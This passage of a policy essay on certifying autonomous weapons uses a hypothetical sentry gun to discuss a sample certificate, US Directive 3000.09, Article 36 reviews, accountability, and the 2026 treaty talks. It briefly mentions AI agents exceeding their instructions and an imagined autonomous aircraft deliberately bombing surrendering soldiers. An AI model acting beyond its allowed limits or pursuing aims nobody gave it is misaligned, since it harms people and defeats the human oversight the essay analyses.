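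Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, signed a later, more permissive memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and officials should grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November, so the details may have changed.

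The rule against repeated reviews saves time, but it requires someone to show that a change is risky before anyone may test for the risk. That may be tolerable for a gun that fires at drones, but if a gun fires at people, the army should have to retest it after every change unless the authority agrees that the change cannot affect whom the gun shoots.

These clauses depend on somebody watching the sentry after it enters service, which armies don't always arrange. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an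 early stage, but the Pentagon office that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Deciding when the authority should withdraw a certificate is harder. Suppose the sentry's true rate is 1 wrongful attack in 1,000 encounters, the worst the authority will accept. With three visitors a day, it has about a two in three chance of making at least one wrongful attack in a year, so a single one does not prove that the machine is worse than the authority thought. Four in a year would be fairly strong evidence, since a sentry with that rate would make four or more in only about one year in 40, but the authority should not wait for that many.

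The authority should therefore look at causes. After any wrongful attack, the gun stays locked until investigators know why it happened. If the cause is likely to recur, one attack is enough to limit or withdraw the certificate. Near misses are also evidence, such as a night when the recognition software labelled a surrendering man as an attacker and the gun held fire only because a guard was in the way.

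### A sample certificate

The following draft is for a sentry gun at a fenced site. All the numbers are invented.

1. This certificate covers one sentry gun with software version 4.2, at the north fence of the depot. It covers no other gun, post or version.
2. The commander may unlock the gun only during an armed conflict, while the fence and its warning signs are intact, visibility is at least 50 metres, the line to the guardroom works and a trained officer is on duty there. If any of these conditions fails, the gun locks itself.
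3. The sentry follows the attached requirement sheet, with one stricter rule. It may fire only at a person who is attacking the people inside. If someone merely climbs the fence, it warns him and calls the guardroom.
4. Examiners have not tested the sentry in snow or with groups of more than ten people. The gun stays locked in both cases.
5. The certificate expires after 12 months, or when the fighting ends if that is sooner.
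6. The gun stays locked until the authority has retested it after any change to its software, sensors, weapon or map, after any new road or building within 500 metres, and after raiders find a way past it or a way to make it fire wrongly. The authority may waive a retest if it explains in writing why the change cannot affect whom the gun shoots.
7. The unit sends the authority a report of every shot, near miss and refused order within 24 hours, with the recording. People who live nearby may report incidents too.
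8. The authority suspends the certificate after any wrongful attack or missing report, and restores it only when investigators have found the cause and engineers have removed it.
9. The authority withdraws the certificate if engineers cannot repair a fault, if anyone has falsified a trial or loosened the rules without approval, or if the army could guard the depot more safely in another way.
10. The examiner signs for the trials, a military lawyer for the answer key, the procurement officer for the decision to buy the sentry, and the commander for the conditions in clause 2. Each gives written reasons.

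Clause 3 is possible because the fence delays an intruder long enough for soldiers to reach him. The sentry therefore doesn't have to decide whether the intruder is a raider, a copper thief or a boy fetching a ball. A sentry on an open road would need a wider rule and much more testing.

Commanders will probably object most to clause 4, because raiders can wait for snow. The army can post human guards on snowy nights. Clause 7 is the easiest to evade, since a unit that has shot a farmer has reasons to say nothing, so the villagers need their own way to report, preferably to someone who speaks their language.

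### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

No international body issues certificates like this. The closest equivalent is the weapons review under Article 36, which each state carries out on its own weapons and need not publish. Corn says very few states have a robust programme for these reviews. He suggests that states buying weapons abroad may have assumed the producing country had already checked them.

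Reviewers ask whether a weapon would be lawful when used as intended, and for the sentry gun the answer depends almost entirely on where and how it is meant to be used. If the manufacturer writes only "perimeter defence", that could mean a desert airfield or a barracks next to a market. The reviewer can give a useful answer only by approving the gun for specified places and conditions.

The army may later move the gun to another town or change its map. Article 36 covers only *new* weapons, and it is doubtful whether either change makes an old gun count as new, so the sample certificate has to cover both.

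Still, better reviews may be the most practical improvement. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that strengthening existing mechanisms such as Article 36 reviews would be the easiest way to make these weapons comply with the law. She also wants tests that include factors relevant to humanitarian law, and wants industry to be required to ensure that a new weapon can be used lawfully.

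The United States goes further than Article 36 by requiring named officials to approve certain weapons. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Under the 2023 text, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Engineers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Some defensive weapons that operators supervise are exempt if they attack only objects, so a gun that shot down drones over the depot might not need the senior review, but the sentry would need it because it fires at people.

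The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each attack. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) shows how the 2012 version made such judgment mainly a matter of design, testing and training. An official defending the policy told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is misleading, because the senior review exists for weapons that can choose targets without an operator.

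The process has other gaps. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* summarises a section of the defence act for 2026 on notifying Congress of such waivers. The Pentagon has also been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

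The rules may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement, so the 2023 version apparently still applies. An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but a certificate should name the version of the policy under which officials granted it. Otherwise, a looser rule next year could quietly widen what they approved.

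Two proposals for the update bear on what a certificate should cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticises the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", because the category determines whether a weapon needs senior approval. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would count the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the depot's sentry relied on a program at headquarters to identify which men were fighters, a certificate for the gun alone would not cover the software that selected the targets.

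### How an army comes to trust a soldier

Armies don't test recruits in 2,995 staged surrenders before giving them rifles. Corn calls the human soldier an autonomous weapon system, since he chooses targets by his own reasoning, and no training can guarantee that he will always choose lawfully. The law still allows him to fight because he serves under responsible command. His instructors teach him to obey, including when he is told not to shoot. His unit commander continues his training, shapes how the unit behaves, and is expected to teach restraint as well as aggression. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can go to prison for crimes by his soldiers that he should have foreseen and failed to prevent.

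Corn argues that a field commander can't fulfil this duty with a truly autonomous weapon, because he can't influence how it reasons. He can only release it and take its judgement "on faith". He would face a similar problem with a replacement fresh from basic training who went into battle before his new unit had trained him, although that soldier would pick up the habits of the people around him within days. The people who develop, review and buy the weapon therefore have to ensure compliance instead.

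He wants the military command requesting a weapon to define the weapon's task and purpose precisely, so that reviewers know what they are judging. The state must set standards of compliance that every such weapon has to meet before it enters service. Military lawyers must then review the weapon, and they need to understand its software well enough to question the engineers. If nobody can validate the manufacturer's claims, the army must not use the weapon.

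Corn thinks these standards should give more confidence in the machine than anyone has in an ordinary soldier, because the commander can't correct the machine later and because experts can inspect software for faults in a way that nobody can inspect a person. His example of a hidden human fault is Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, whose superiors did not foresee what he would do.

The claim about inspection is weaker than it was in 2016. Engineers can inspect a governor with written rules, but nobody can read through millions of trained parameters and find the one case in which the sentry will shoot a man with his hands up. Corn also understates what a commander can do. At the depot, the commander decides where the gun stands, when to unlock it and how strict its rules are, and he sees the reports. Although he can't train the sentry to show restraint, he can remove it from the fence if it performs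 badly one night. Clause 10 therefore makes him responsible for the conditions of use and others responsible for the software.

Corn sees no reason to restrict a machine's use of force more than a soldier's once the machine has passed a proper review. The sample certificate is much stricter, partly because a depot guard doesn't need to keep the initiative in battle, as the armies Corn has in mind do. A soldier who has passed his training also knows many things that nobody tested, such as what a wedding is, and the stricter clauses make up for the machine's lack of that knowledge.

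### Who answers for the shot

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have plainly surrendered, and asks who could fairly be blamed.

Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to use robot soldiers that choose their own targets, because fighting justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the killing, and he argues that nobody can. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and the more it decides for itself, the less they control what it does. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target. Blaming the machine makes sense only if someone could punish it, which Sparrow thinks would require it to be able to suffer.

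The American government assigns responsibility in advance. The official quoted by NOTUS says it lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". A prosecutor then knows whom to investigate, but this doesn't answer Sparrow's question of whether it is fair to blame an operator for a choice she didn't make and couldn't foresee.

The people who set the tests and sign the certificate are better candidates for responsibility. They know which scenes the examiners left out and what error rate they have accepted, and they can refuse to sign. Corn proposes a similar idea, "procurement responsibility", which would extend command responsibility to the officials who approve the weapon. He admits that current doctrine doesn't support this, because it applies to people with authority over those who commit the crime, and procurement officials rarely command anyone.

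Unpredictability may also be a weaker excuse than Sparrow supposes. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue from negligence law that a person has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. AI agents are now widely known to exceed their instructions sometimes, so whoever deploys one can't escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted the particular act. Likewise, officials who approve a gun that chooses its own targets know that it may shoot someone who is surrendering. The argument supports compensation better than imprisonment, because a war crime usually requires intent or something close to it.

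Who is to blame for the death of the man at the tree line depends on how it happened. If the examiner skipped the trials at dusk and signed anyway, she can fairly be held responsible, and so can an official who knew this and approved the gun. If the commander unlocked the gun in fog, against clause 2, the blame is his. If everyone did their work properly and the sentry shot the man because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, nobody is guilty. The same is true when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake, and few people think this makes it wrong to send soldiers.

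Sparrow could reply that his aircraft killed the men on purpose, not by mistake, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would have been too great a burden. A soldier who did that would be a murderer, whereas the signatories, at worst, took a risk. Punishing them as murderers because they agreed to take the blame would make them scapegoats.

This seems right about machines that form plans of their own. It applies less to the sentry, which forms no plans and whose wrongful shots will mostly be recognition errors. The signatories can be held responsible for accepting too high a risk of those errors, which is wrong even though it isn't murder. An authority shouldn't sign the certificate if it can't rule out that the machine will pursue aims nobody gave it.

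Several signatures can also make it easier for each person to rely on the others, so each of the four people in clause 10 signs for one thing. The written reasons matter too, because officials will tend to approve requests if rejecting them takes more work. Under the counter-drone memo, as ExecutiveGov describes it, an official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, but the memo's published summary includes no such duty for one who approves.

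### The negotiations of 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and mines. Its members decide by consensus, so a few governments can delay the rest. On 5 September 2026 the convention's group of experts finished three years of work with a report on what a new agreement might contain.

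According to Human Rights Watch, the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with humanitarian law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethical considerations, and to the design and development of the weapons. It also covers only humanitarian law, while an earlier draft covered all international law. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still thinks the text is good enough to start negotiations.

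The loss of design and development may be the most serious one for anyone trying to certify a machine. If Corn is right, whether an autonomous weapon obeys the law is mostly determined before any commander sees it. An agreement that covered only use would put the duties on the people with the least control over the software.

Dropping "predictability" from the text may matter less than it appears. Conroy points out that the word has no agreed meaning as a requirement, and that what counts as predictable enough depends on who is deciding and what they want to achieve. She adds that people carefully planned some of the worst AI-assisted harm to civilians, using software that did exactly what they asked. A sentry that always shot people with raised hands would also be predictable. Still, if the word had stayed, states could have argued about how to measure it. The text now includes neither that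 word nor "reliability", so it provides no obvious basis for requesting an error rate.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. A News reports that it gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. That could be a binding protocol, but the states didn't commit to one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument.

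By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including a majority of the convention's members. Human Rights Watch (2026), writing with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argues for a treaty partly because armies are already testing and deploying these weapons, and rules will be harder to agree once their use is routine. The people most at risk from the sentry may also be citizens of another country, who at present have no say in its pass mark and no right to see its test results. A treaty could give them both, which no national certificate can.

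Governments that oppose new binding rules generally answer that existing law already applies. The United States has also argued against making "human control" the standard. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, its delegation told the UN experts that an operator who reflexively presses a button whenever a machine recommends a strike has control but exercises hardly any judgement, while good automation can carry out a human judgement. It is fair to say that control doesn't guarantee judgement, but that supports a better-drafted rule as much as it supports having no rule.

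Anderson and colleagues, one of whom used to head the Israeli army's international law department, oppose a ban for different reasons. They argue that automation arrives in small steps, so no stable line separates permitted weapons from forbidden ones, and that a ban would give up machines that might spare civilians. They propose adapting existing law instead. Corn adds that if lawyers forbid weapons that could comply with the law, soldiers may stop taking the law seriously.

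These arguments work better against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against a treaty on how states must test them. A careful army would have little trouble meeting duties to review a weapon again after it changes, report wrongful attacks and name the people who approved the weapon. States that say their own reviews are enough would also be more convincing if they published some of them. The difficulty is checking compliance, because although inspectors can count missiles, an army can replace a robot sentry's software minutes after they leave.

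The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under that treaty, no authority could certify the depot's sentry gun for use against people, however well it did in its trials, though it might still certify one that shot down drones. The expert group has until late 2028 to make its recommendation.
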